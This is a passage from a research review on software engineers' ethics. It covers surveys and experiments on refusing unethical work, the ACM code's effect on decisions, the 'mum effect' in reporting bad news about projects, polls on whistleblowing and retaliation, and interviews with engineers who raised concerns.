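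In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. They told participants that the survey would help educators understand students' job search preferences. They first asked which companies the students had applied to, then asked about military work, exploitative working conditions, privacy and other issues. When a student expressed concern about a practice but had applied to a company connected with it, the researchers presented examples and asked for an explanation. This design let them compare students' stated concerns with their job applications.

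Only 55 per cent of the students in this position said they were less likely to apply to the company. Of those who would not change their decision, about a fifth said prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. About another fifth said they needed to find out more or that it depended on their exact role, and roughly another fifth argued that such companies were impossible to avoid or offered some other moral justification. One respondent said they would take "an internship from Satan" rather than go homeless. Students have less bargaining power than experienced engineers, and applying for a job is not the same as accepting it. One student said a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would count when deciding whether to take the job.

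Developers answering hypothetical questions can easily forget the pressure of a deadline or a manager waiting for an answer, and may overestimate how bravely they would behave. They may also underestimate it if they imagine refusing alone and overlook colleagues who might have joined them. These possible errors are a reason to prefer evidence of past behaviour where it exists.

Many practitioners have faced this situation themselves. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38 per cent said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among those who reported ethical issues in their employer's software, a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed one.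 Only 37 per cent of the participants were software developers (the others included testers, data scientists and project managers), and about a third lived in Africa, so the percentages may not apply to Silicon Valley. But they do show that some people fail to act on an objection because they have no opportunity to, which a question about willingness would not reveal.

Pay can put pressure on developers, as can fear. Duca told IT Brew that some developers worry about finding another job if they lose their current one, but he thought most were held back by their job's comfort and stability. Both groups might give the same survey answers, though job protection would help only those worried about finding another job.

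Many developers may also think the decision is not theirs. Fudzilla's *Developers leave moral choices to management* reports that in the 2018 Stack Overflow survey, 58 per cent held upper management responsible for the ethics of code, 23 per cent the person who came up with the idea, and 20 per cent the developer who wrote it. A developer who puts the responsibility on management can sincerely call a feature wrong, build it, and feel she has kept to her own standards. The ACM and IEEE codes rule out this division of responsibility because they oblige engineers to act whatever their managers decide.

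In the London survey, by contrast, two thirds of AI researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for what those systems do. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2018 figures come from a choice between three parties, whereas the AI researchers could agree with the statement and also hold managers responsible. Some respondents might also have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean executives, and others programmers. O'Donovan and colleagues also found some evidence that researchers see a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Nearly a quarter of the worries they collected were about what other people do with AI.

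Some of the students studied by Abdalla and colleagues gave a different excuse, that the company would hire somebody else if they turned a job down. Whether this is true depends on how many other candidates would take the job. If most would, one person's refusal achieves little beyond a clear conscience, but the company will have real difficulty filling the job if most would also refuse. A student who underestimates how many others share her objection will therefore find the excuse more convincing than it is.

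### How much engineers would give up

Asking people to rank their priorities reveals more about what they would sacrifice for an ethical commitment than asking whether they agree with a general principle. When the students ranked six considerations in choosing a job, listed by Abdalla and colleagues, pay came first, with an average position of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Location, work-life balance, workplace culture and professional development came in between. This suggests that for most of these students, ethics would decide between two offers only if the offers were otherwise close. A minority may still have put ethics first, and a low rank does not mean that a student would accept any job.

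A comparison with people outside the industry also suggests that AI practitioners' commitments are not unusually strong. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) summarises a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022) that asked AI practitioners, crowdworkers and a representative sample of the American public about twelve values for responsible AI, such as privacy and fairness. Practitioners gave relatively more weight to fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, but tended to rate the values as less important overall. They may care less about these values, or they may give fewer high ratings because they know how hard it is to satisfy all twelve at once.

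The surveys support the conclusion that most respondents hold ethical commitments in general terms, and that a sizeable minority say they would act on them even if it meant some personal sacrifice. In 2019, nearly a third of the machine-learning researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. More respondents say they would act when the wrong is grave and the question describes it explicitly. Fewer would probably act than say they would, though the surveys cannot show how many fewer. But even a quarter of developers refusing or escalating a task would disrupt many projects.

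Researchers could measure the strength of a commitment more directly by asking a developer whether she would refuse to build a feature she has already called wrong, as the consequences rose from an argument with her manager to the loss of a bonus to the loss of her job. They could then repeat each question, adding that four of her colleagues had already refused. A developer who then changed her answer would have the same commitment as before, but would no longer have to act on it alone.

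## Experiments on ethical decisions and on reporting bad news

Surveys record what engineers say they would do but rarely show what would change their answers. An experimenter can test this by varying one feature of a situation, such as how many people a defect would harm, and randomly assigning people to each version. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, that feature is the likely cause. Most of these experiments use imaginary situations, so participants are still predicting what they would do.

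### Reading the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a technology company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The researchers told the control group only that the company had strong ethical standards.

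Everyone then read eleven short cases and, for each, chose between two actions or "unsure". Seven cases came from questions on a programmers' forum and four from an earlier study of business students. In one, a hospital's intensive care unit has not paid its bills, and an automatic kill switch is about to disable software that critical equipment depends on. The developer can remove the switch or let it activate. In another, which resembles Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, a new device exceeds legal limits on electromagnetic fields. A manager suggests writing software that detects when a regulator is testing the device and hides the problem.

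McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the eleven cases, for students or professionals. In the test-cheating case, 21 of the 49 professionals with the code and 21 of the 56 without it said they would start writing the software.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If each group of professionals split about evenly between the two options, a single test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 27 percentage points (2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/49 + 1/56))). If the code changed the decision of one professional in ten, the test would detect this only about one time in six. The researchers also corrected for running many tests, which made small effects even harder to detect. They acknowledged that more participants might have produced significant results.

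The published counts lean slightly in the code's favour. If honesty, protecting other people and refusing improper requests count as the ethical choices, professionals with the code made the ethical choice more often than those without it in eight of the eleven cases, and by about 7 percentage points on average across all eleven. The largest gap was in the hospital case, where 71 per cent of those with the code would remove the kill switch, against 50 per cent of those without it. Among students the average gap was about 4 points. Some of these classifications are debatable, and a pattern found by searching the results afterwards may have arisen by chance. But a single test of each person's total score would have been more likely to detect a small, consistent effect than eleven separate tests.

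Both groups heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the null result means only that the code had no detectable effect beyond that of a general reminder. Adopting a code might have a larger effect at a firm that never mentions ethics.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had agreed to write the test-cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 had. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways. McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might decide differently if they saw the parallel between their own choices and a well-known case. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the result provides little evidence about experienced developers.

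### Whether codes can work in other ways

Gogoll and colleagues would expect a null result, since they argue that codes are too open to settle particular decisions. Their argument explains some of the cases better than others. A developer who finds evidence that could help an injured customer sue the company has obligations to both sides, and may find support for either choice in a list of values. But a code that puts the public good first plainly rules out cheating a regulator's test, and 43 per cent of the professionals who had the code would still have started the work. Since the code gave them clear guidance, they may have lacked the motivation to follow it.

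Gogoll and colleagues want development teams to deliberate about ethics as they work. In their example, a team that has to keep birds off a property proposes spikes, a falcon, high-pitched noise and relocation, then weighs the ethical merits of each. Discussion also has an advantage over reading a code of ethics alone, because the members hear one another's objections.

Defenders of codes can reply that a code can work without changing a developer's private judgement. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier research in which a code also gives employees a reason to decline unethical tasks. Gogoll and colleagues mention a list of metaphors for how people use codes, including a shield, a fire alarm and a club. All three uses involve other people. The experiment did not test this defence, because its participants were filling in a questionnaire and had no manager to persuade.

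Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, and two that found no significant effect. Gogoll and colleagues cite 57 interviews on business ethics, which suggested that fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour.

### Kinds of wrongdoing and the effect of ethics courses

Engineers may find some kinds of misconduct harder to report than others. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals’ Reasoning*, Cech and Finelli (2022) surveyed 120 employed US engineers, not all of them in software. The engineers imagined working on a phone camera and being the only one to discover that their boss was falsifying data. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer one of four versions, in which the false data concerned toxic materials, the camera's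 performance on different skin tones, its compliance with disability law, or the number of sexual harassment reports in the division.

Compared with engineers who read about toxic materials, those who read the harassment version agreed more strongly that reporting would be outside their comfort zone (by 0.97 points on a five-point scale) and that colleagues might respect them less for it (by 0.85 points). For the disability version, the differences were 0.64 and 0.65 points. For the skin-tone version, they were smaller and could be due to chance. All these figures are imprecise because only about 30 engineers read each version.

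The answers about respect are second-order beliefs. The boss falsifies data in every version, but engineers expected less support from colleagues in some versions than in others. An engineer equally committed to honest data in both cases might therefore report a toxic material but stay silent about harassment figures. Because the colleagues were imaginary, the experiment cannot show whether these expectations were accurate.

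Cech and Finelli mainly wanted to know whether earlier ethics training made a difference, but they could not assign that training at random. About a third of the engineers recalled undergraduate training in ethical responsibilities. They were much less likely to call the falsified data irrelevant to their work, by a full point on the scale, but were about as comfortable reporting it as other engineers. The 19 per cent who recalled training in responsibilities to public welfare were more comfortable reporting the data, by 0.47 points, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Engineers who already cared about ethics may have chosen such courses, or remembered them better, so the training may not have caused any of these differences.

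*Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025), a Google-funded study at Princeton, evaluated a technology ethics course. Students also chose whether to take this course. The researchers planned to survey students before and after it, but only 33 of those who took it completed both surveys, so they compared 67 students who had finished the course with 315 similar students who had not taken it.

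The course students averaged 5.77 on a seven-point scale of how far they saw ethical issues in a technology project, and the others averaged 5.20. The course students also said they would give more weight to society's goals (5.72 against 5.36) and less to the organisation's (4.74 against 5.13). However, Foster-Hanson and colleagues reported no significant difference in awareness when a scenario left the ethical problem unstated, as it would be in a real job.

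The course students also believed more strongly than the others that developers normally put their own careers first. They may be right, since the course covered institutional failures and whistleblowers who struggled to raise the alarm. But if their future colleagues care more about society than they think, such a course could strengthen students' commitments while leading them to underestimate how many people share those commitments.

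### The mum effect in software projects

An engineer who recognises a problem still has to decide whether to report it. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser gave the name "mum effect" to people's habit of "keeping Mum about Unpleasant Messages". Researchers who study the effect in software projects usually divide the decision into three steps, borrowed from whistleblowing research. A person first judges whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether it is their own responsibility to report it, and finally how willing they are to do so.

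Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested this model for reports inside and outside the organisation by varying the impact of a project's failure and the degree of wrongdoing. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly, with mixed results. Again, people who thought that someone should report the bad news felt more responsible for doing so, but only for reporting it internally. Contrary to the original result, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command. Perceived wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible people felt. Petter and colleagues suggested that company scandals and new laws since the first experiment might have made people more sensitive to these issues.

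The replication casts doubt on the final step, from feeling responsible to being willing to report. Three experiments done between the original study and the replication do support that step. All three had students as participants and come from Park's (2007) dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*.

### A lethal bug, step by step

In the first experiment, Park and co-workers recruited 159 undergraduates from introductory business courses at a large American university and kept the answers of 155. The students averaged 22.7 years of age and two and a half years of work experience. Each student read one of four scenarios, assigned at random.

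In the most serious version, the student works for a company that makes radiation machines for cancer patients. New software will go to thousands of hospitals and treatment centres next week. The student discovers a bug that could give lethal doses to 99 per cent of patients. Someone else caused it, and the student faces no personal liability. But the boss dislikes hearing about bugs, and the company has fired people for reporting them. If the student stays silent, nobody will ever know they found it.

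A second version reduces the share of patients at risk to one in a billion. The other two versions replace the radiation machine with investment software that would bankrupt either 99 per cent of clients or one in a billion. The students then answered three questions about whether they would tell the boss, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Their average willingness to tell the boss was as follows.

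| Share of people affected | Lethal radiation | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 6.26 | 5.89 |
| One in a billion | 5.14 | 4.71 |

Across the two products, average willingness was 6.07 when nearly everyone was at risk and 4.95 when almost nobody was. The difference of 1.1 points is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. But it resulted from an enormous change in the stakes, and real defects would usually differ much less in risk. The scale may have hidden part of the effect, because students who already answered 7 could not go higher.

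Even for the one-in-a-billion bug, the average was above the midpoint of 4, although the company in the scenario had fired people for such reports. The respondents were students and the job was imaginary, so they could easily give a brave answer without risking their own jobs.

Park also used path coefficients to estimate how strongly each step in the model led to the next. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when one measure rises by one standard deviation, the next rises by half a standard deviation, if the other measures in the model stay the same. The coefficient was 0.38 from perceived impact to the judgement that someone ought to report the bug, 0.58 from that judgement to personal responsibility, and 0.57 from responsibility to willingness. Their product is only 0.13, whereas the correlation between perceived impact and willingness was 0.57. Much of that correlation must therefore come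 from something other than these three steps. Students may have reacted directly to the thought of dead patients, without first considering whose job it was to speak.

Students who rated themselves as more moral were also somewhat more willing to report, but talkative students were not significantly more willing than quiet ones.

Park's full model accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in willingness, compared with 24 per cent in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Neither percentage measures only the effect of what the researchers changed. Most of the 51 per cent comes from students' other answers in the same questionnaire, and someone who feels responsible for telling the boss will naturally say they are likely to do it. The averages and their spread imply that the share of people at risk, which the researchers assigned at random, accounted for only about 14 per cent.

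### Blame, deadlines and the manager's reaction

In the second experiment, published in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008), 159 students imagined finding serious defects in a software project. The defects were either in the student's own module or in one from an outside supplier, and delivery was due in either one month or twelve. The scenario included a warning that students could lose their jobs if a delay turned out to be their fault, so changing who was to blame also changed their personal risk.

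Students were more willing to report when they could show that the supplier was at fault. A close deadline also made them more willing, but only indirectly, by making them more likely to think that someone ought to report the defects and that the duty was theirs. The total effect, direct and indirect, was about 0.26 for blame and 0.12 for urgency. The result for blame suggests that engineers may be less willing to report their own mistakes. This matters because the person who wrote the faulty code often understands it best and has the most to lose by reporting it.

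*Organizational Silence and Whistle Blowing on IT Projects* (Park and Keil, 2009) reports the third experiment, which tested part of Morrison and Milliken's theory of organisational silence with 250 students and eight versions of a company. The versions varied in whether the manager welcomed bad news, whether the company centralised decisions and had no formal feedback channels, and whether top managers differed from the student in age, gender and ethnicity. The manager's behaviour had by far the largest effect on the perceived climate of silence (a coefficient of 0.48), followed by demographic differences (0.18) and company structure (0.14). The climate of silence in turn strongly reduced willingness to report (−0.56).

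For a firm, this suggests that a new reporting form would achieve less than a manager who reacts well to bad news. But the experiment cannot show whether fear or a sense of futility discourages reporting, because Park and Keil measured the climate with a single score. That score combined answers about whether speaking up would be worth the effort, whether it could endanger the student's career, and whether management would react positively.

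### From role-play to a real job

Role-play is better at showing which circumstances matter than at showing how many people would speak up. If students exaggerate their courage by about the same amount in every version, the exaggeration cancels out when researchers compare the versions, but not if real fear changes how people respond to the circumstances. An engineer with a mortgage might report a lethal bug whatever the consequences but keep quiet about a minor one, in which case the seriousness of a defect would matter more at work than in Park's experiment. Another engineer might be too frightened to report either, so seriousness would make no difference.

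Role-play also has an advantage over asking people about their own past. In pilot interviews, McNamara and colleagues found that people might not remember ethical decisions at work or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face, so the researchers used imaginary cases instead.

Students are an unreliable substitute for professionals because they can be either more or less scrupulous. In the experiment on the ACM code, 40 per cent of the professionals said they would start writing the test-cheating software, compared with 19 per cent of the students. But half of the professionals would tell a customer about a critical bug that they had already fixed, compared with 40 per cent of students, and 60 per cent would remove the hospital's kill switch, compared with 46 per cent of students. Park argued that the students had enough work experience to imagine being team members, but participants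 in a role-play do not have to face a real project manager afterwards.

The mum-effect scenarios also concern a simpler problem than many ethical disputes at work. Everyone can agree that a radiation machine should not kill patients, so the student only has to decide whether to pass on a fact. But when an engineer objects to a surveillance feature, the manager may already know about the feature and approve of it. A welcoming manager might therefore make it easier to report a bug but not to challenge a product's purpose.

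In both Park's radiation scenario and the one that Cech and Finelli used, only the participant knows about the problem. This makes the choice easier to study, but it means the participant cannot find out that a colleague has the same concern. Experiments that correct people's false beliefs about their peers come closer to the situation of the eight engineers who would each refuse to build a feature if four others did.

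## Surveys of misconduct seen, reported and kept quiet

The students in Park's experiments could report a lethal bug without risking a real job. Other researchers have asked working engineers what problems they had encountered, whether they reported them and what happened afterwards. Some of the most striking percentages in these surveys describe only a small part of the sample, such as the people who kept quiet.

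### British engineers on safety and bad news

The largest of these surveys of engineers covered all branches of the profession. GoodCorporation, a business ethics consultancy, carried it out in 2022 for the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK. The Academy's *Ethics in the engineering profession* (2023) gives the results for 1,594 practising engineers and technicians. GoodCorporation reached 844 of them through professional institutions and employers, and a market research firm found the other 750. For comparison, the research firm also surveyed 4,000 people from the UK workforce, including 640 engineers or technicians.

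Ninety-four per cent of the engineers agreed that people should report serious harm to safety "regardless of any possible effect on their career". But a third said their work made them feel ethically compromised, and 35 per cent agreed with the statement "I am asked to take shortcuts that I feel are unacceptable". Thirty-six per cent said their organisation's culture discourages bad news, and the same proportion said that being a team player there means not raising concerns or objections.

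If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent of them (94 + 36 − 100) must think both that engineers should report serious dangers whatever the consequences and that their own organisation discourages bad news. These engineers have reason to expect trouble if they act on this commitment. The audit gives no figure for how many of them had ever seen or reported such a danger. The 94 per cent figure also applies only to serious harm to safety, and an engineer could agree that such harm should be reported while thinking that a misleading privacy notice is not worth challenging.

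The engineers compared well with other workers on general questions. Eighty-one per cent said their organisation had a strong ethical culture, against 66 per cent of the workforce. The results were mixed on more specific questions, for which GoodCorporation calculated net scores by subtracting the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. Engineers were much more likely than the workforce to say there were unacceptable shortcuts (−13 against −43), but less likely to say that they sometimes had to accept misconduct (−6 against +9). On whether the culture discourages bad news, the scores were −12 and −15, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

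The audit's text gives 48 per cent as the share of engineers who disagreed with the statement, the only reading that fits their net score (36 − 48 = −12). One chart's legend instead labels 48 per cent as the share of the workforce who feel discouraged, so readers could easily conclude that engineers feel much freer than others to deliver bad news.

The audit has no separate results for software engineers. Its closest evidence is a survey of 49 engineering firms, which rated how relevant various risks were to them from 1 to 10. Firms in digital technology, IT and computing gave 6.70 to the risk that their products might harm users or others, compared with 7.79 for all firms. The sample is small, and it covers the views of companies, which their engineers may not share.

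GoodCorporation struggled to find participants and called its findings "indicative". Engineers whose employers forwarded the survey may also work for better firms than most. The audit concluded that "many" engineers feel dissuaded from raising concerns, but *Review of ethical cultures and practices in UK engineering*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's official response for the profession, uses the word "some" instead.

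### How many of 280 software engineers reported wrongdoing

A smaller poll did focus on software engineers, with the polling firm Survation questioning 280 of them in the UK on 25 October 2023. Junade Ali, a British software engineer and computer scientist, led it for Engprax, a company that sells software audits and investigations and so may benefit from alarming results. Engprax announced the results in *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing* (2023). The 75 per cent is a share of only those engineers who had reported wrongdoing, of whom there were 116 according to Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out*. The other numbers are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

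| Group | Percentage | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the poll | 100 per cent | 280 |
| Suspected wrongdoing at work | 53 per cent of everyone | About 148 |
| Reported it to their employer | About 78 per cent of those who suspected it | 116 |
| Met retaliation the last time they reported | 75 per cent of those who reported | 87 |
| Suspected wrongdoing but never reported any | About 22 per cent of those who suspected it | About 32 |

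Ali's figures therefore suggest that about four in five of the engineers who suspected wrongdoing spoke up at least once. He was more pessimistic, telling Computer Weekly that speaking up is rare in some workplace cultures and describing a "bystander effect", in which engineers accept that something is wrong but stand back. The poll did not count how many of their suspicions engineers reported, so those who spoke up may still have kept quiet on other occasions.

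This result is compatible with the finding that 74 per cent of Silicon Valley developers said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedoms, because a developer can report a concern and still do the work.

Engprax also stated that 59 per cent feared retaliation from management and 44 per cent from colleagues. These figures describe only engineers who stayed silent, so it would be wrong to say that 59 per cent of all software engineers keep quiet out of fear. Neither Engprax nor Computer Weekly gives the size of the silent group. If it is the 32 or so engineers who never reported anything, 59 per cent is about 19 people, and the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points even for a random sample. The group may be larger, because Survation may also have asked engineers who reported one problem about others they had not reported.

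The 75 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because it covers only the 116 engineers who reported wrongdoing. *So Am I Dr. Frankenstein?* (Ali, 2024) summarised the poll as finding that 75 per cent "reported facing retaliation for reporting wrongdoing at work", which sounds like three quarters of all the engineers. The 87 people who reported retaliation are 31 per cent of the full sample of 280. Engprax scaled them up to about 145,000 engineers across the UK. Its margin of error of 5.85 percentage points applies to the full sample. For the 116 who reported wrongdoing, the margin is about 8 points, so the true figure for such engineers would probably lie between 67 and 83 per cent if the sample were random.

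This poll counted as retaliation anything from dismissal, bullying or a refused promotion to "being treated differently", and the published results don't show how many engineers experienced each. An engineer whose manager became cooler towards her counts the same as one who lost her job. Respondents may also have been wrong about why they were treated badly, since managers refuse promotions for many reasons and rarely admit to retaliation. The poll defined wrongdoing just as broadly, including bribery, discrimination, negligence and breaches of professional standards, so many of the reports may have had nothing to do with the software's effect on the public.

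Another result from the same research suggests that much of the retaliation was not severe enough to silence people permanently. Only about one in six software engineers felt unable to express concerns, ask questions or admit mistakes without fear of negative consequences. If these were the same 280 people, that is about 47 of them, so at least 40 of the 87 who had faced retaliation felt able to speak without such fear. Some may have moved to a better employer, and others may have been thinking of everyday technical concerns rather than accusations of wrongdoing when they answered.

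Ali found similar confidence about everyday problems in May 2024, when another polling firm surveyed 250 software engineers in the UK and 350 in the United States. Seventy-nine per cent in the UK and 90 per cent in the US said they could discuss and address problems quickly during their last project. This question is closer to the mum effect than to whistleblowing. The answers may also reflect time and resources as much as fear, because an engineer who can freely discuss a problem but has no time to fix it might answer no.

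### What happens after someone speaks up

To find out whether engineers are right to think that speaking up is futile, researchers have to ask what earlier reports achieved. Olson and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners, of whom 123 saw ethical issues in their employer's software. When asked how often they could intervene, 30 of the 121 who answered said rarely or never. That is a quarter of those who answered and about 14 per cent of the whole sample.

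Another 19 per cent (23 of 122) said they rarely or never gave their views on ethical issues to more senior colleagues. In their discussion, Olson and colleagues described this group as uncertain whether senior colleagues would consider their concerns, but the survey question covered only whether respondents had shared their views, not why. Some may have thought the matter too small. The other 81 per cent gave their views more often, which agrees fairly well with Engprax's finding that most engineers who suspect something report it.

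Speaking up often worked, by these practitioners' own account, though 31 of 116 (27 per cent) said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. Those who shared their views more often also tended to report more influence (correlation 0.585). Olson and colleagues suggested that people whose concerns have no effect may speak up less. People who persist may also be more likely to succeed, or open-minded managers may both invite more comments and act on more of them.

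The answers varied widely by country and group. Women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views influenced the product. But the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 61 Black women from the Global South, so the effects of race, gender and country are almost impossible to separate. Olson and colleagues suggested that the large number of South Africans may explain the pattern. They cited *Ubuntu*, a philosophy of communal responsibility, and South African corporate governance rules that give weight to employees and communities as well as shareholders, but their survey measured the influence of neither. Comparing men and women of different races within the same South African firms would be a better test.

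A Finnish survey suggests that reporting problems achieves less. Virta and Järvinen's *Working-life ethical issues faced by engineers* describes a survey sent to 6,000 members of a Finnish association for engineers and architects in all fields, a third of them retired. The 433 who completed it described 135 ethical problems from their working lives. In 32 per cent of these cases, decision makers ignored or buried the issue. In 29 per cent they discussed it but took no action, and in 25 per cent respondents mentioned negative reactions to raising it. Policies or practices changed in only 13 per cent.

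The cases described may be worse than average. About 60 per cent of the respondents, or some 260 people, had faced an ethical problem at work, but many of them did not describe one. Those who did may have chosen a case that still bothered them, and problems that a manager fixed quickly are easy to forget. More than half of the cases concerned harassment, poor management and other relations between people at work, and none involved AI.

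### Other workers

In 2024 the Institute of Business Ethics surveyed 753 employees in the UK about conduct at work. According to Nelson, in *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*, 18 per cent had been aware of illegal or unethical conduct in the past year, and 35 per cent of those did not report it. About two thirds did report it, somewhat fewer than the four fifths of software engineers in the Engprax poll.

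The gap between 18 and 53 per cent is not evidence that technology firms behave worse, because the two surveys covered different periods. The Institute asked about a single year, whereas Engprax's figure covers suspicions with no stated time limit, so an engineer with a long career had more chances to suspect something and to report it.

*Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, found a similar rate of misconduct. Twenty-two per cent had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, and 33 per cent said that fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting issues. The 33 per cent is not directly comparable with Engprax's 59 per cent, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, most of whom had witnessed nothing, while Engprax's figure is a share of people who had already kept quiet.

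Retaliation is also common outside software. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026) cited a 2023 survey in which 46 per cent of whistleblowers faced it. Engprax's higher figure of 75 per cent could equally reflect its broad definition or something particular to software firms.

### Fear and futility

The surveys give good reason to think that fear keeps some engineers quiet. Fear of management and fear of colleagues were the two most common reasons for silence in the Engprax poll, so no more than 44 per cent of the silent engineers can have named any other single reason, such as a belief that reporting was pointless. The fear has some basis, because many of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered for it.

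But what happened to people who reported wrongdoing may not show what would have happened to those who kept quiet. Engineers may report mainly where they trust their managers, in which case those who kept quiet were in more danger than one would infer from the 75 per cent figure. Or they may report mainly when they have found something serious enough to threaten a manager's career, in which case a colleague who kept quiet about a smaller complaint would have been safe. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar complaints in similar teams.

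Fear of colleagues includes a belief about what those colleagues think. An engineer who expects her team to turn on her presumably thinks they would disapprove of her report. She may be wrong if most of them privately share her concern, but the poll could not show whether they did. She may also be right even if they agree with her, since colleagues who think a practice is wrong can still resent someone who puts the project or their bonuses at risk.

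There is less direct evidence that people keep quiet because they think reporting is futile. CIR Magazine's *Bullying and sexual harassment going unreported in the workplace* reported that two in five UK employees in the Institute's survey cited fear for their job, or doubts that the organisation would take corrective action. It is unclear from the article whether two in five gave each reason or whether that is the total for both. An employee can also hold both beliefs. Someone who thinks a report has a one-in-ten chance of changing anything may accept a small risk to her career to report a lethal bug, but not to report a dishonest cookie banner.

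The Finnish cases suggest that engineers who expect to be ignored are often right. Hunt and Ferrario (2022) reviewed the software engineering literature and found that researchers had barely explored whether whistleblowing is effective. Existing research treated reporting as a matter of individual morals and responsibility, which is of little help to an engineer who is willing to report but has seen managers suppress earlier complaints.

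### Misconduct that nobody noticed

All these surveys count the misconduct that people noticed. Suppose two firms each sell users' location data illegally. At the first, engineers can inspect the whole system, and 60 of 100 say in a survey that they have seen wrongdoing. At the second, the work is so compartmentalised that only two of 100 know where the data goes. The first firm would appear to have thirty times as much misconduct, although both do the same thing.

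Many engineers seem to see only part of what happens. In a survey by Olson and colleagues, only about a third of practitioners said it was always clear how their code would affect users. In the Finnish survey, 68 per cent of upper managers had encountered ethical problems at work, compared with 38 per cent of ordinary employees and officials. Virta and Järvinen suggested that this was because managers have longer careers and a wider view of the workplace.

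Outsiders noticed a problem that the respondent and the project group had missed in only two of the 135 Finnish cases. Respondents could describe only problems they eventually heard about, so engineers may miss more than this suggests. Respondents noticed 74 per cent of the problems themselves, and others in their project group or workplace noticed 51 per cent, so in at least a quarter of cases both did. In those cases, a complaint might have found support if the people who noticed had known about each other.

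A rise in observed misconduct is ambiguous for the same reason. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) said that the share of employees aware of misconduct in the Institute of Business Ethics's international survey rose from 18 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2024. The Institute reported that awareness of ethics training at work rose from 52 to 60 per cent over the same period. Employers may have behaved worse, or staff may have become better at recognising misconduct.

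The surveys can also overstate misconduct. If ten engineers see the same falsified test, they count as ten witnesses even though there was one incident, and some suspicions are mistaken. But a poll of working software engineers misses anyone who left the profession after retaliation, and some who stay may not trust a survey with their employer's secrets. To estimate how much misconduct goes unnoticed, researchers would need a source that does not depend on anyone at the firm having seen it, such as an independent inspection of the software. They could then compare its findings with what the staff had said.

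## Interviews and long-term studies inside technology firms

The Engprax poll counted the engineers who reported wrongdoing, but it did not record what they told their managers or how managers answered. An interviewer can ask an engineer to recount events in order, from the first doubt about a task to the day the engineer won, gave in or left.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed software engineers for *It's about power*, asking whether they had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on and letting them decide what counted as ethical. The survey ran from May to August 2022 and drew 115 responses from people with an average of 17 years' coding experience, 21 of whom also gave interviews. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Most were contractors, worked for firms that sell to other businesses, or wrote software for companies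 in other industries.

The respondents selected themselves. Widder and colleagues advertised on Twitter, programmers' message boards and Stack Overflow's blog, but also in channels devoted to software ethics, and people who had never had a concern had little reason to reply. The study therefore can't show how common such concerns are, as the researchers acknowledged. An engineer's account can still show that a particular sequence of events happens, and may explain why, but it is one person's memory of a dispute, and the manager might remember it differently.

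### From a bug to the whole business

Military uses were the most common concern (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Fewer respondents mentioned environmental damage, job losses and inequality. One respondent's company collected customer location data that its product did not use. Another respondent had worked on an interface that falsely told shoppers that an item had almost sold out.

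Widder and colleagues found that the outcome of raising a concern depended on how much of the business it called into question. They distinguished concerns about a bug, a feature, an entire product and the organisation's reason for existing. Employers usually want bugs fixed, so an engineer who reports one often wants what the employer wants. At the other extreme, an interviewee at a payday lender accepted his own task of preventing fraud but objected to the lending itself. He thought he could not raise this with the founders because he would be asking them to close the company.

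Small requests could fail too. A virtual reality developer suggested that the software support different skin colours and people with only one hand, as a well-known competitor's did, and was told that "nobody asked for it".

### Two engineers who resigned

One consultant had both kinds of experience. He reported a possible fault in software that simulated construction cranes, when everyone was already worried about several serious crane accidents. The firm investigated and found a data entry error.

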